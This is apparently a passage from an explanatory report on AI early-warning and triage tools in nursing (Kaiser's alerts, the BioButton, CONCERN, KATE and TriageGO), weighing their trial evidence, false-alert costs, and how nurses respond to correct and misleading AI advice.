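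The mortality result is possible even if most alerts aren't useful. A difference of 3.8 percentage points means one death avoided for about every 26 patients who reach the threshold. The alert doesn't change whether the other 25 live or die, although some may go home sooner or avoid intensive care. A rapid response nurse who answers one alert per shift could work for weeks without meeting a patient whose life the alert saved, and she couldn't tell which patient it was if she did. A study of 43,949 stays can detect a benefit that small, but Mitchell is better placed to notice how many of his trips were unnecessary.

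He is also right that the monitor misses patients, because the researchers reported a sensitivity of only 49%. His rounds may catch some of the patients it misses. They also depend on a nurse being free to walk around. Kaiser's programme paid for that kind of nurse time, so his method and Kaiser's result could both be evidence that this staffing helps.

### What a false alert costs

Paulson and colleagues report about 16,000 alerts a year across the 21 hospitals, or roughly two a day at each. If half are false and each false alert takes the rapid response nurse an hour, false alerts would use about an hour of nursing time per hospital per day. Across all 21 hospitals, that is 8,000 hours a year, equivalent to four or five full-time nurses. An hour is a high guess, since Mitchell did not make clear whether the hour he mentioned covered one alert or several. At 20 minutes per false alert, the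 total would be a third as large. Neither estimate includes the time of the remote nurse, the physician or the bedside nurse who has to answer questions.

That workload is small if the alerts save close to 520 lives a year. If every alert, true or false, took an hour, the rapid response nurses would spend about 31 hours per death avoided, or 77 hours if the true number is 209, the study's lower limit. Keeping a rapid response nurse free around the clock takes far more time, at 8,760 hours a year for each hospital and about 184,000 for all 21. A hospital could avoid most of the expense by buying only the software, but it might then lose most of the benefit.

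The harm to other patients depends on timing. A rapid response nurse who spends one hour in 24 on false alerts has about a 4% chance of being busy with one when an emergency call comes in, assuming that the two are unrelated. On a bad day they may well coincide. For example, she might spend from 15:00 to 15:50 assessing a flagged man who turns out to be sitting up and eating, and then doing the paperwork. Meanwhile, a ward nurse is worried about a woman whose score is still below the threshold. If the ward nurse calls for help, the rapid response nurse can leave the man and go. If the ward nurse is only uneasy and would have mentioned the woman on a round, nobody hears about her for another 50 minutes.

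The alerts should allow nurses some flexibility, because they come up to 12 hours before a predicted deterioration and, according to Escobar and colleagues, do not require an immediate response. A rapid response nurse could see a sicker patient first, if her hospital's rules allow it. However, the remote nurses check whether each hospital follows the programme's standards, and Kaiser ranks the hospitals. In its 2025 report, Kaiser praises the intensive care nurses at Antioch for ranking first six years in a row and for consistently following the workflow. The ranking could discourage a nurse from postponing an assessment that she thinks is pointless.

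Escobar and colleagues looked for harm to ward patients who never triggered an alert. Their risk of death was about the same with the programme as without it (relative risk 0.97, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.02). They left hospital slightly more slowly, at 98% of the previous rate, perhaps because staff attention went elsewhere, though there could be another cause. Mitchell said that false alerts take nurses away from patients already flagged as high-risk, but as a group the flagged patients did better with the programme. Some patients could still have waited too long without it showing in the averages.

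### The BioButton pilot

UC Davis Health, also in Northern California, tried a wearable sensor instead of software that reads the chart. In November 2023 it launched the BioButton for bone marrow transplant and cancer patients, which the manufacturer called a "transformational program" (BioIntelliSense, 2023). The device sticks to the chest and continuously tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, told Scientific American that its alerts showed changes in vital signs without specifics and often turned up nothing. Managers had suggested that it could help detect bleeding in the brain early, but she said slurred speech and difficulty waking usually come before changes in the signs it measures. The hospital dropped the device after about a year, saying the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Beebe said this was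 because nurses were already noticing the sickest patients much faster. By contrast, Houston Methodist's *BioButtons Improving Patient Vitals Collection Systemwide* describes expanding the device's use from four units to every ward outside intensive care, with a remote team watching the readings, much as Kaiser's nurses do.

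## CONCERN, a warning system built on how nurses chart

CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs) is an early warning system that estimates how worried nurses are from their charting, whereas Elven Mitchell asks them in person. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to check him more often than required and to write more about him, so the pattern of her entries may reflect her judgement even while his readings look normal. Sarah Rossetti of Columbia University and Kenrick Cato of the University of Pennsylvania, both nurses, lead the project.

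### Charting as a sign of worry

The idea for CONCERN came from studies of nurses' optional chart entries. *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, Columbia University's web page for the project, summarises a 2013 study of the records of 15,000 ward patients and 145 patients with cardiac arrests. Within 48 hours, nurses charted six to ten more vital signs and about one more optional comment for patients who died than for those who survived. Sicker patients get more checks anyway, so this correlation doesn't show that the nurses had noticed anything the doctors had missed.

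*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) lists the signals in an early version of the model. The model counts how often nurses measure each of five vital signs and how often they attach a comment to one. It also counts notes, as-needed drugs given and scheduled drugs withheld, and it treats entries at unusual times separately from the rest. Another part searches the notes for 21 topics, including chest pain, an abnormal mental state and general concern. The model doesn't use the vital-sign values, so a heart rate of 140 counts the same as one of 70.

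*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) gives two examples. A nurse might take vital signs every two hours when the ward's policy requires them every six. Or she might withhold metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, because the patient's heart rate is around 60 when it is usually around 90. A rate of 60 is normal for most people, so a score based only on the current heart rate would not flag it.

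Researchers criticised Epic's first sepsis model for relying on clinicians' behaviour, but CONCERN is designed to rely on it. This makes more sense for CONCERN because the signal comes from the nurse and the warning also goes to doctors, who may not know that the nurse is worried.

### Two patients with the same readings

Imagine two men of 70 on a ward that requires vital signs every six hours. Both are on oxygen all night. By 04:00 their charts look like this:

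| 20:00 to 04:00 | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Readings at 20:00 and 02:00 | Heart rate 84, breathing rate 18, oxygen 95%, blood pressure 108/64 | The same |
| Extra sets of readings | None | 22:00, 00:00 and 03:30, all similar |
| Comments | None | 00:00: "Turned up from 2 to 4 litres to keep him at 95%." |
| Scheduled drugs | All given | Blood pressure tablet withheld at 22:00 |
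| Notes | None | 03:40: "Greyer than at start of shift. Says he feels fine." |

A score based only on vital signs would give both men the same total. CONCERN would count the second man's extra readings, comment, withheld tablet and note, and would probably rate him higher risk. The exact result would depend on the algorithm, which the project treats as intellectual property and does not share.

The comment about oxygen is the most worrying entry, because the nurse had to keep turning up the supply to hold his reading at 95%. But a newly qualified nurse who charts everything could produce a similar record for a healthier man. The first patient's short record could mean that he slept well, or that his nurse was busy with another patient all night. In the 2021 paper, Rossetti and colleagues accept that it is not always possible to distinguish an expert nurse's actions from those of an inexperienced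 one.

### The score and the expected response

Every hour, the software processes a patient's last 24 hours of entries and estimates the risk of deterioration in the next 24. The trial version used a large set of decision trees, which the developers built with records from 217,166 hospital stays. The risk score appears as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list, the first screen that nurses and doctors see when they log in. No alert box interrupts them. Double-clicking the icon opens a page with the factors behind the score and its trend over up to 72 hours.

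The developers limited the number of raised scores to prevent alert fatigue. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021), sets the share of red patients at 2% to 3%. It gives two targets for yellow, 10% in one passage and 20% to 25% in another. A 30-bed ward would usually have three to seven yellow patients and no more than one red. Rossetti and colleagues expect the yellow scores to be the most useful, since staff will usually already know that a red patient is in trouble.

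A CONCERN warning does not require any particular action. In KMWorld's *Tacit knowledge contributes to better hospital patient outcomes*, Rossetti says that CONCERN "does not tell the medical staff what to do". According to the article, the clinical team normally responds by meeting. A nurse in Adam Hart's position at St. Rose would therefore have had no automatic fluid order to refuse, unless the hospital had added one.

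Rossetti's team often says that CONCERN predicts deterioration 42 hours earlier than other systems. The figure comes from a comparison with two scores based on vital signs, the Modified Early Warning Score and the National Early Warning Score. A red CONCERN score predicted an event 48 hours away about as well as a high score on either of the others predicted one six hours away. This does not mean that every patient gets 42 hours' extra warning, and the comparison did not include newer models such as Kaiser's.

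### The trial

The trial appeared in Nature Medicine in April 2025. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, had already posted the results as a preprint. A computer randomly assigned 74 wards and intensive care units at four hospitals in the north-eastern United States either to show the score or to continue as usual. Each of the two health systems ran the trial for a year between October 2020 and October 2022. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays, which work out as follows for every 1,000:

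| First event of the stay | With CONCERN | Usual care | Risk with CONCERN, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 5.5 | 9.5 | 35.6% lower |
| Sepsis | 44 | 57 | 7.5% lower |
| Unplanned move to intensive care | 15 | 14 | 24.9% higher |
| Cardiac arrest | 3.7 | 4.6 | No clear difference |
| Discharged alive without any of these | 931 | 916 | 10.7% higher rate of discharge |

The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in risk of death is 22% to 47%. The unadjusted absolute difference is about one fewer death per 250 stays. The sepsis result is weaker, partly because the 2021 protocol did not list sepsis among the trial's outcomes.

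The preprint also reports that patients' stays were 11.2% shorter with CONCERN, but its adjusted ratio of 0.914 corresponds to a reduction of 8.6%. The unadjusted averages, 157.9 hours with it and 172.7 without, also differ by 8.6%, or about 15 hours. The project's web page still gives 11.2%.

### Which deaths the trial counted

The rows in the table add up to 1,000 because the analysis stopped at each patient's first event. A patient who developed sepsis, moved to intensive care and died there would count under sepsis, not death. In each group, about 2,080 patients had sepsis, a cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer first, and the results table does not show how many of them later died. Deaths among these patients could easily outnumber the 446 the trial counted.

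The headline figure of a "35.6% lower risk of death" is therefore narrower than it sounds. Suppose the score led staff to move a dying man to intensive care on Monday, and he died there on Wednesday. He would be counted in the third row of the table instead of the first, so the death rate would appear to fall even though he died. After adjustment, CONCERN's wards had roughly three fewer deaths and three more transfers per 1,000 stays. Such cases could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, because most patients who go to intensive care survive.

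Columbia University reports that, in a later analysis of 1,013 stays with an unplanned transfer, fewer patients from CONCERN's wards died in hospital. This is only partly reassuring, because if the score led staff to transfer patients who were less ill, the death rate among transferred patients would fall even if the transfers helped nobody. A count of all deaths in each group, whether or not the patients were transferred, would be more convincing.

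The trial also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order or moved to comfort care before any of these events. That is reasonable for a study of preventable deaths, but if a yellow score prompted earlier conversations about resuscitation, the trial would have excluded more of the patients who were going to die from CONCERN's group.

### What randomising wards can establish

The researchers randomly assigned whole units, because a nurse who saw the score for one patient would find it hard not to apply the same idea to the next. Random assignment makes the trial stronger in that respect than Kaiser's staggered launch, but with only 74 units, the groups could still differ by chance. The usual-care group had 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group had nine, and the usual-care patients had slightly more long-term illness. Adjusting for differences between the groups barely changed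 the result for deaths, but it lowered the estimated reduction in sepsis from 18% to 7.5%.

Staff knew whether they could see the score. That is unlikely to affect whether a death gets recorded, but it could affect when doctors transfer or discharge patients, just because staff are paying more attention. The hospitals also trained staff on CONCERN's units, put up posters and appointed local champions. The trial can show that the algorithm and these measures together changed outcomes, but not how much of the change came from the algorithm. An ordinary vital-signs score with the same icons and training might have done nearly as well.

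The size of the effect is another reason to want a second trial. Kaiser's programme, which had dedicated nurses who were required to respond to alerts, reduced deaths by 16% among the patients it flagged. CONCERN's reported reduction was twice as large, even though it was measured across all patients, most of whom presumably had green scores, and nobody was required to respond to the scores.

The developers may have wanted more transfers to intensive care, since a doctor who believes the warning will move the patient sooner. Columbia University also describes an analysis of 54 patients with sepsis in which those who moved sooner after their score rose were less likely to die. The group was small, though, and doctors may have had reasons to delay moving the others. Liu, in a commentary for JournalFeed, admires the trial but advises hospitals to increase their intensive care capacity before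 adopting the system. At the trial's rates, a hospital with 20,000 such stays a year would have about one more unplanned transfer a week.

### Whether the nurse or the score gets heard

In the 2021 paper, Rossetti and colleagues write that CONCERN makes the bedside nurse's concern visible to the rest of the team. The tool may not tell the nurse anything new, because, they write, she already knows the patient is at risk. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says the system works by "making nurses' expert instincts visible to the entire care team". A nurse's teammates rarely read her flowsheet comments. With paper charts, she could put a coloured sheet at the front or circle a number in red, but the EHR has nothing as noticeable.

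The preprint adds that doctors often expect a change in the physiological data, while nurses recognise risk from subtler signs. The score might persuade doctors to act earlier. But if a doctor won't come when a nurse says she is worried and comes when the icon turns red, he is responding to a computer's version of her concern, and the hospital still hasn't taught him to listen to nurses.

The problem would be worse when the nurse and the score disagree. If a nurse rings about a patient who seems vaguely unwell and the doctor sees a green icon, he may have a new reason not to come. The protocol acknowledges that staff might overlook green patients and relies on training to prevent it.

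A hospital could also ask nurses how worried they are about a patient. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) found in *The fifth vital sign?* that a simple score for nurses' worry predicted deterioration accurately. Rossetti and colleagues object that such scores add to nurses' documentation, though one more number is a small addition to the hundreds they already enter each shift. A direct score also lets a nurse state her own judgement and revise it. But experts often cannot explain what alerted them, and a junior nurse might be too embarrassed to report a hunch that her charting would reveal.

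The objection is a good reason to require doctors to respond to a worried nurse, whatever colour the icon is. It is a weaker reason to switch CONCERN off, because a patient whose doctor ignores nurses is still better off if the doctor notices the icon. A trial could compare wards that display nurses' own worry scores with wards that display CONCERN's scores.

### When charting habits change

The developers built the model from records made between 2015 and 2019. If nurses chart differently now, the same number of entries may mean something else.

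Short staffing could hide the signal, because a nurse with too many patients may have no time for extra checks on the one she worries about most. Rossetti and colleagues point out that the trial found a benefit despite the poor staffing of the pandemic years, which suggests that the system can still work when staffing is somewhat short. But the preprint has no results by staffing level, so the benefit could have come mainly from the better-staffed shifts.

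Clinicians who tried a prototype raised a related problem, late charting. Because the model uses a full day of entries, it eventually includes the late ones. A three-hour delay matters little if the warning comes two days ahead, but it matters a lot if a patient gets worse in one afternoon.

New rules could add entries that have nothing to do with a nurse's worry. If a ward starts requiring vital signs every four hours instead of every six, every patient gets two more sets a day. The software emails the team when the volume of an entry type differs from its past level, so the team should notice a sudden change. A slow decline over many months might be harder to spot. Monitors that chart readings automatically also make the frequency of entries less informative. Rossetti and colleagues expect nurses to add more comments to such readings, and plan to adapt the model.

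AI-drafted entries could have a similar effect. If software drafts a note for every patient on every shift, a note no longer suggests that a nurse was worried. A draft could also omit text that the model might have recognised as a concern, such as "Daughter says he isn't himself". These effects are inferences, because the trial ended in October 2022, nearly two years before UNC's nurses began using Art's shift notes, and did not test CONCERN with them.

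Nurses who know about the score could also change it. One who wants a doctor to come might add extra readings to turn the icon yellow, while another might chart less to avoid attention, as some nurses already say they do with documentation flags. The score could also sustain itself without anyone trying to influence it, because a yellow icon makes a nurse check the patient more often, and her extra entries help keep it yellow.

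The researchers anticipated changes of this kind, and their protocol allowed them to update the model every three months. According to Rossetti, they checked the model's performance at the first health system before launching at the second, and decided that it needed no update. This is some evidence that nurses' adaptation did not quickly ruin the predictions. But the check covered less than about a year at one health system, and it did not test whether nurses had changed how they charted.

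Updating the model on newer records could also weaken its warnings. If CONCERN works, heavily charted patients get help sooner and more of them survive. A model trained on their records could learn that heavy charting is a weaker sign of danger, and stop warning about similar patients who still need help. Even before CONCERN, more charting was not always a bad sign. An early study of 201 patients with cardiac arrests, which Columbia University also summarises, linked charting vital signs more than once an hour in intensive care to better survival.

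### Later studies and deployments

*Conceptual framework for prediction models of patient deterioration based on nursing documentation* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2025) tested the approach on data from 208 US hospitals. Columbia University says the results show that charting patterns can predict deterioration beyond the original health systems. It calls the study independent, although Rossetti and Cato co-wrote it. The study used existing records, so it supports the prediction method but cannot show that displaying a score saves lives.

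CONCERN's scores agreed with experts' chart reviews for 97% of 265 patients at a rural community hospital, but high agreement is easy to reach if most patients are green. Another analysis of the main trial found a larger reduction in deaths among patients whose first language was not English. These patients may find it harder to tell a doctor that they feel worse, so a nurse's observations could matter more for them. The finding is only a subgroup result, and the researchers want further evaluation.

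Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New predictive tool helps capture bedside observations of nurses* (2022) announced plans to install CONCERN in Nashville, alongside projects at Mass General Brigham in Boston and Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis. CU Anschutz's *Nurses power AI model to improve care of hospitalized patients* says that adult hospitals around the country are now implementing it and that researchers are adapting it for Children's Hospital Colorado. The work on well-resourced children's hospitals lost its National Institutes of Health grant early in the third year, but the American Nurses Foundation has funded a version for children's care in hospitals with fewer resources.

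The project's web page still lists a federally funded study of CONCERN at five health systems, running until January 2027. The study's grant began in April 2023 and also covers children's wards, so it may be the grant that was cancelled. If so, the largest planned evaluation of CONCERN in everyday use has lost its funding.

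## Emergency triage software that checks the nurse's priority level

CONCERN infers a nurse's worry from her charting, but a triage nurse in an emergency department records her judgement as a priority level from 1 to 5. This level affects who waits, and software can easily compare it with the level it calculates. KATE, made by Mednition, alerts the nurse when the two differ. TriageGO, which began at Johns Hopkins and is now a Beckman Coulter product, recommends a level to the nurse. The EU's AI Act classifies emergency triage systems as high-risk.

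### How a nurse assigns a level

According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), on which level 1 is the most urgent. The nurse works through up to four questions in order. If the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing, he is a level 1. If he is newly confused, in severe pain or distress, or at high risk of getting worse, he is a level 2.

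For any other patient, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resources he will need before he can go home or to a ward. Two or more make him a level 3, one makes him a level 4, and none makes him a level 5. Any number of blood tests counts as one resource, so blood tests and an X-ray make two. Finally, she checks his vital signs. If an adult's heart rate is above 100, his breathing rate is above 20 or his oxygen saturation is below 92%, she has to consider a more urgent level.

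The top two levels therefore depend on how much danger the patient is in, and the other three mostly on how much care the patient will need. TriageGO's developers argue in ACEP Now's *Data Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* (2023) that this leaves too much to intuition. Staff see the most urgent patients within minutes and often send levels 4 and 5 to a separate fast track. Level 3 patients, who make up 50% to 70% of the total, face long waits.

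The handbook reports that nurses' accuracy is 59% and warns that colleagues sometimes press the triage nurse to choose a less urgent level because the department is full. Software that assesses each patient separately has the advantage of avoiding this pressure.

### Before or after the nurse decides

KATE reads the triage record, including the free-text reason for the visit, and predicts the level an expert would choose. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI and triage redesign*, an article sponsored by Mednition, says KATE notifies the nurse when the level she chose and her documentation don't match the patient's risk. In an example from TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage*, a patient with a fever does not mention his sickle cell disease, but KATE can find it in his EHR and flag that he needs more urgent care.

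TriageGO recommends a priority level before the nurse assigns one. According to *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* by Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), it uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and means of arrival to predict the chances of emergency surgery, of intensive care or death in hospital, and of admission. If either of the first two chances is high enough, it recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the chance of admission. The recommendation appears within seconds, with a short explanation. The nurse then marks whether she agrees and assigns her own level, according to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article.

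If the nurse chooses a level before seeing the software's recommendation, her opinion is independent and the hospital has a record of it. But responding to a notification can then mean reversing a decision she has just made, possibly in front of the patient. She may also take the absence of a notification as confirmation. If the recommendation comes first, she can use it before sending anyone to the waiting room, but she may look for reasons to agree with it, and laboratory studies have found that wrong advice can mislead clinicians. Nobody can tell afterwards what level she would have chosen alone, either.

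The ESI and TriageGO also have different targets. A healthy 25-year-old man with mild stomach pain might need blood tests and an ultrasound scan. Those count as two resources, so a nurse who follows the ESI handbook correctly makes him a level 3. TriageGO might recommend level 4 because it correctly predicts that he will almost certainly go home rather than be admitted.

The opposite problem arises with a severe allergic reaction or an opioid overdose. These patients need help within minutes but often go home the same day, so a model that predicts admissions may underrate their urgency. Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues (2020) criticize outcome-based tools for this in *Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning*. They have a stake in this criticism because they built KATE, a competing tool, but the handbook also says that a patient's likely discharge should not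 affect whether he is a level 1.

### The 2021 KATE study

Ivanov and colleagues published their study of KATE in the Journal of Emergency Nursing in March 2021. They developed KATE on 2015 and 2016 records from two US hospitals and drew a random sample of 800 records to test it. Three clinicians trained in the ESI read each record without seeing the hospital nurse's level. If all three agreed, the study used their level as the correct one. Otherwise, the team discussed the case and consulted the handbook. The team discarded 71 records because the documentation was too thin or they could not agree.

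| Correct level, according to the reviewers | Records | Nurses correct | KATE correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0% | 60% |
| 2 | 145 | 41% | 80% |
| 3 | 277 | 77% | 83% |
| 4 | 210 | 68% | 76% |
| 5 | 92 | 23% | 50% |
| All | 729 | 60% | 76% |

The row for level 2 matters most, because nurses had given 58% of those patients a less urgent level. The abstract describes KATE's overall accuracy as 26.9% higher than the nurses', a relative difference equal to 16 percentage points.

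The comparison favoured KATE in two ways. Before the test, KATE trained on expert clinicians' corrections to 19,652 other records on which it and the nurse had differed. These clinicians appear to be the same three who later set the correct answers for the test, so KATE, unlike the nurses, would have learned from thousands of their decisions. The reviewers also set those answers from the written record alone. If a nurse chose level 2 because a patient looked grey but didn't write that down, the reviewers could easily have counted her as wrong.

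Working alone, the reviewers matched the final answer they had helped to set only 75% of the time on average. Hospital admissions provide a comparison that doesn't depend on the reviewers' opinions. Of the patients later admitted, nurses had placed 36% in levels 1 and 2, and KATE would have placed 60% there. Admission isn't the same as urgency, but the gap suggests that the nurses were missing some sick patients.

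Mednition funded the work in the KATE paper, and all but one of the paper's authors were Mednition employees or contractors. The 2023 handbook isn't fully independent of the paper, because two of the handbook's four contributors also worked on it. The handbook also takes from the paper its figure of about 43% for nurses' accuracy in identifying high-risk patients.

No nurse saw KATE's output in the study, and the later results from hospitals are weaker evidence. UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts told TechTarget that nurses' accuracy had risen from around 55% to between 65% and 70%. Inspira Health in New Jersey reported that the share of high-risk patients with too low a priority fell from 51.1% to 39.9%. Both made other improvements at the same time, and Inspira created two new nursing roles. About 40% of Inspira's high-risk patients still got too low a priority with KATE running, so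 either KATE missed many of them too, or nurses often kept their own level.

### TriageGO at three emergency departments

Taylor and colleagues tested TriageGO in daily use and published the results in NEJM AI in 2025 as *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*. They compared the 180 days before and after its introduction at three emergency departments in one health system in the north-eastern United States. The departments started at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. Levin and colleagues' follow-up puts the total at 174,648 visits (the news article has 176,648, probably a misprint) and gives these changes:

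| Level the nurse assigned | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |

The median stay in the department fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the researchers attributed 15.6 minutes of that drop to the tool. Patients reached their first treatment area sooner. According to the news article, high-priority patients also reached critical care over two hours sooner, and nurses identified more of the patients who later needed it.

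The move out of level 3 was deliberate, as a Johns Hopkins white paper shows a "targeted acuity distribution" for TriageGO beside the usual one for the ESI. The table therefore shows that nurses changed how they used the scale, but not that their earlier levels were wrong.

A before-and-after study cannot rule out other causes, such as the season. At the first department, the "before" period began in November 2020, during the pandemic. Levin and colleagues credit the tool with making room for 9.6% more visits, but some of that increase could be patients returning to hospital as the pandemic eased. Their team includes employees of Danaher, which owns Beckman Coulter. More seriously, the study did not follow patients after they left the department. Chest pain became more common among patients at levels 4 and 5, and the study cannot show whether any of them came back with a heart attack.

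### A level 3 that might be a 2

Suppose a 58-year-old woman arrives with nausea and pain in her upper abdomen. Her heart rate is 104, and her other vital signs are normal. The nurse chooses level 3 because she expects the patient to need blood tests and a scan. She reconsiders because of the heart rate, but stays with level 3 because the patient has just hurried in from the car park. KATE then alerts the nurse that the patient may be a level 2, partly because the patient's EHR lists diabetes, which can make a heart attack feel like indigestion.

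One bed is free, and the next will take 50 minutes. A man of 70 with back pain, also a level 3, has been waiting for the free one. The result depends on what is wrong with the woman:

| | She is having a heart attack | She has an inflamed stomach |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse changes to level 2 | She gets the bed, and the man waits 50 more minutes | The man waits 50 more minutes, with no benefit to her |
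| Nurse keeps level 3 | The man gets the bed, and she waits at least 50 minutes | The man gets the bed, and she waits safely |

If the software is wrong and the nurse follows it, the man will probably just be uncomfortable for longer. But if his back pain comes from a leaking artery that both the nurse and KATE missed, the delay could kill him.

Now suppose the nurse chooses level 2 and the software recommends downgrading to level 3. If the nurse accepts and the software is wrong, a woman having a heart attack goes to the waiting room. A wrong upgrade usually makes other patients wait longer, while a wrong downgrade puts all the risk on one person who is already in danger. It therefore makes sense for a nurse to accept an upgrade on weaker evidence than a downgrade.

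Ten wrong upgrades a day, at 50 minutes each, would still add more than eight hours of waiting in total, and nobody would connect those hours with the software. Even correct upgrades take beds. In the KATE study, the reviewers put 20% of the test patients in level 2, while nurses had put about 12% of all patients there. In a department with 200 visits a day, the reviewers' stricter standard would mean about 16 more level 2 patients a day, and the handbook already says that some level 2 patients will have to wait.

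The nurse can often get more information before choosing a priority level. An electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity, takes about ten minutes and doesn't require the bed. It won't detect every heart attack, but an abnormal result would settle the question of priority. If the result is normal, the nurse can repeat the vital signs once the woman has rested.

In KATE's first weeks at UMass Memorial, a nurse disagreed with its assessment of how ill a patient was, and about 20 minutes later the patient had a seizure. Ken Shanahan, who runs emergency medicine there, told TechTarget that the nurses were "definitely sold at that point". Staff will remember a case like that more readily than one in which a nurse was right to ignore a notification and the patient waited and went home.

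### Agreement as a measure of accuracy

Inspira gives managers a performance dashboard for each nurse and uses it to decide who needs more training. If such a dashboard measured how often a nurse agrees with the software, nurses could score better by accepting the software's mistakes. If KATE were right 76% of the time, as in the 2021 study, a nurse who never made a mistake would agree with it only 76% of the time. A nurse who accepted its level for every patient would agree with it 100% of the time but be wrong about almost one patient in four.

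In Taylor and colleagues' study, however, nurses who often agreed with TriageGO generally did better than the software alone, and those who seldom agreed did worse. The researchers caution that the first group may have been better nurses, who could tell when to follow the software. To outperform it, they must also have been right in many of their disagreements with it. A manager who pushed them towards full agreement would lose that advantage.

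Adding a nurse's judgement to a model's doesn't always improve predictions. In a study summarised by epocrates, Nover and colleagues (2025) asked triage nurses to predict which patients the hospital would admit. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and a model 85.4%, and combining the two was no better than using the model alone. Predicting admission is a narrower task than judging urgency, and a model trained on 1.8 million past visits should be good at it.

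Any accuracy score also depends on who defines the correct priority, so a nurse could look careless by one standard and overcautious by another. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* applied fixed criteria to 5.3 million visits at Kaiser Permanente and estimated that nurses gave too low a priority to 3.3% of patients and too high a priority to 28.9%. In the KATE study, the figures were 19.8% and 20.4%. Kaiser's nurses may have been more cautious, but much of the sixfold difference in the share given too low a priority probably comes from the different definitions.

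Hospitals could get a fairer measure by having experienced triage nurses review a sample of records without seeing the priority level that the original nurse or the software assigned. The sample should include cases where the two agreed, because both can be wrong. The hospital would also need to know which level the nurse chose before seeing the software's, and what happened to the patient.

### Whether new nurses lose skill

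UMass Memorial consulted the Massachusetts Nurses Association, a union, about KATE. The union's executive director, Joe-Ann Fergus, says in Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026) that clinicians are already losing skill where hospitals have introduced AI in triage. She thinks the risk is highest for newer clinicians, who start using AI earliest in their careers. She also points out that the system will go down at some point and staff will have to manage without it.

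Fergus gives no data, and none of the studies of KATE or TriageGO tested how well nurses triage after the software is switched off. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* cites the closest evidence, interviews with Swedish primary care nurses who had moved from telephone to text-based triage. They said they had lost the "clinical ear", the ability to hear urgency in a caller's breathing or hesitation. The interviews suggest that a skill can fade when the job stops requiring it, but these nurses lost theirs because they could no longer hear the caller, whereas a nurse using KATE still meets the patient.

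Ivanov and colleagues expect the opposite, that immediate feedback could teach nurses to triage better. They cite a refresher course after which the share of patients given too low a priority fell from 26.3% to 9.3%. But nurses on a course learn the reasoning, while a notification may show only that they should have chosen a different priority level. Inspira's leaders say their data help them support newer nurses. They also admit that they no longer have experienced nurses in triage every day, so without the software a new nurse may have to triage alone.

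Experience doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The handbook cites research in which experienced nurses tended to set patients' priority too low and newer nurses tended to set it too high. In *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, a Chinese interview study, nurses who had used AI triage said it reduced the differences between experienced and inexperienced staff. That helps patients now, but it would also make a loss of skill harder to notice, because a new nurse's priority levels would look fine as long as the software was running.

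Whether the nurse or the software picks a level first probably matters here too. A new nurse who has to choose a level before KATE responds practises the judgement with every patient. With TriageGO, she could get through a busy shift by checking whether each recommendation seems reasonable, which is easier and probably teaches her less. To test this, a hospital could give new nurses the same written cases, without software, when they start and again a year later, and compare results across departments that use KATE, TriageGO or neither.

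## Experiments on how nurses respond to right and wrong AI advice

Written cases can test how nurses respond to AI advice, as well as whether they have lost skill. Researchers who choose the cases know in advance whether the software is right, which nobody on a working ward knows at the moment of decision. They can therefore compare how nurses do with good advice, bad advice and none. One of the largest experiments of this kind took place at Ohio State University, and several smaller ones help show how far its results apply to practising nurses.

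### The Ohio State experiment

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, who study how people work with machines, published the experiment in npj Digital Medicine in June 2025. The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each of them played the part of a nurse monitoring patients from a distance and reviewed 10 real cases from intensive care. The screen always showed the patient's demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, describe four versions of it:

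- no help from AI
- a prediction, given as the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention
- annotations that highlighted the data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations

Participants rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients who turned out to have an emergency and low ratings to those who didn't. Compared with working without AI, they did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

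Both ranges are relative to the participants' performance without AI. Because a fall can exceed 100%, the measure must be one that can drop below zero, which rules out a share of patients or of correct answers. Morey and colleagues do not give the formula, but the gap between participants' average concern ratings for emergency and stable patients would behave this way. If participants without AI gave emergency patients an average of 7 and stable patients a 4, the gap would be 3 points. An improvement of 60% would widen it to 4.8. A fall of 100% would mean that participants worried equally about both groups, and a fall of 120% would mean that they worried slightly more about the stable patients. Such a reversal fits the researchers' remark that misled participants consistently took emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse.

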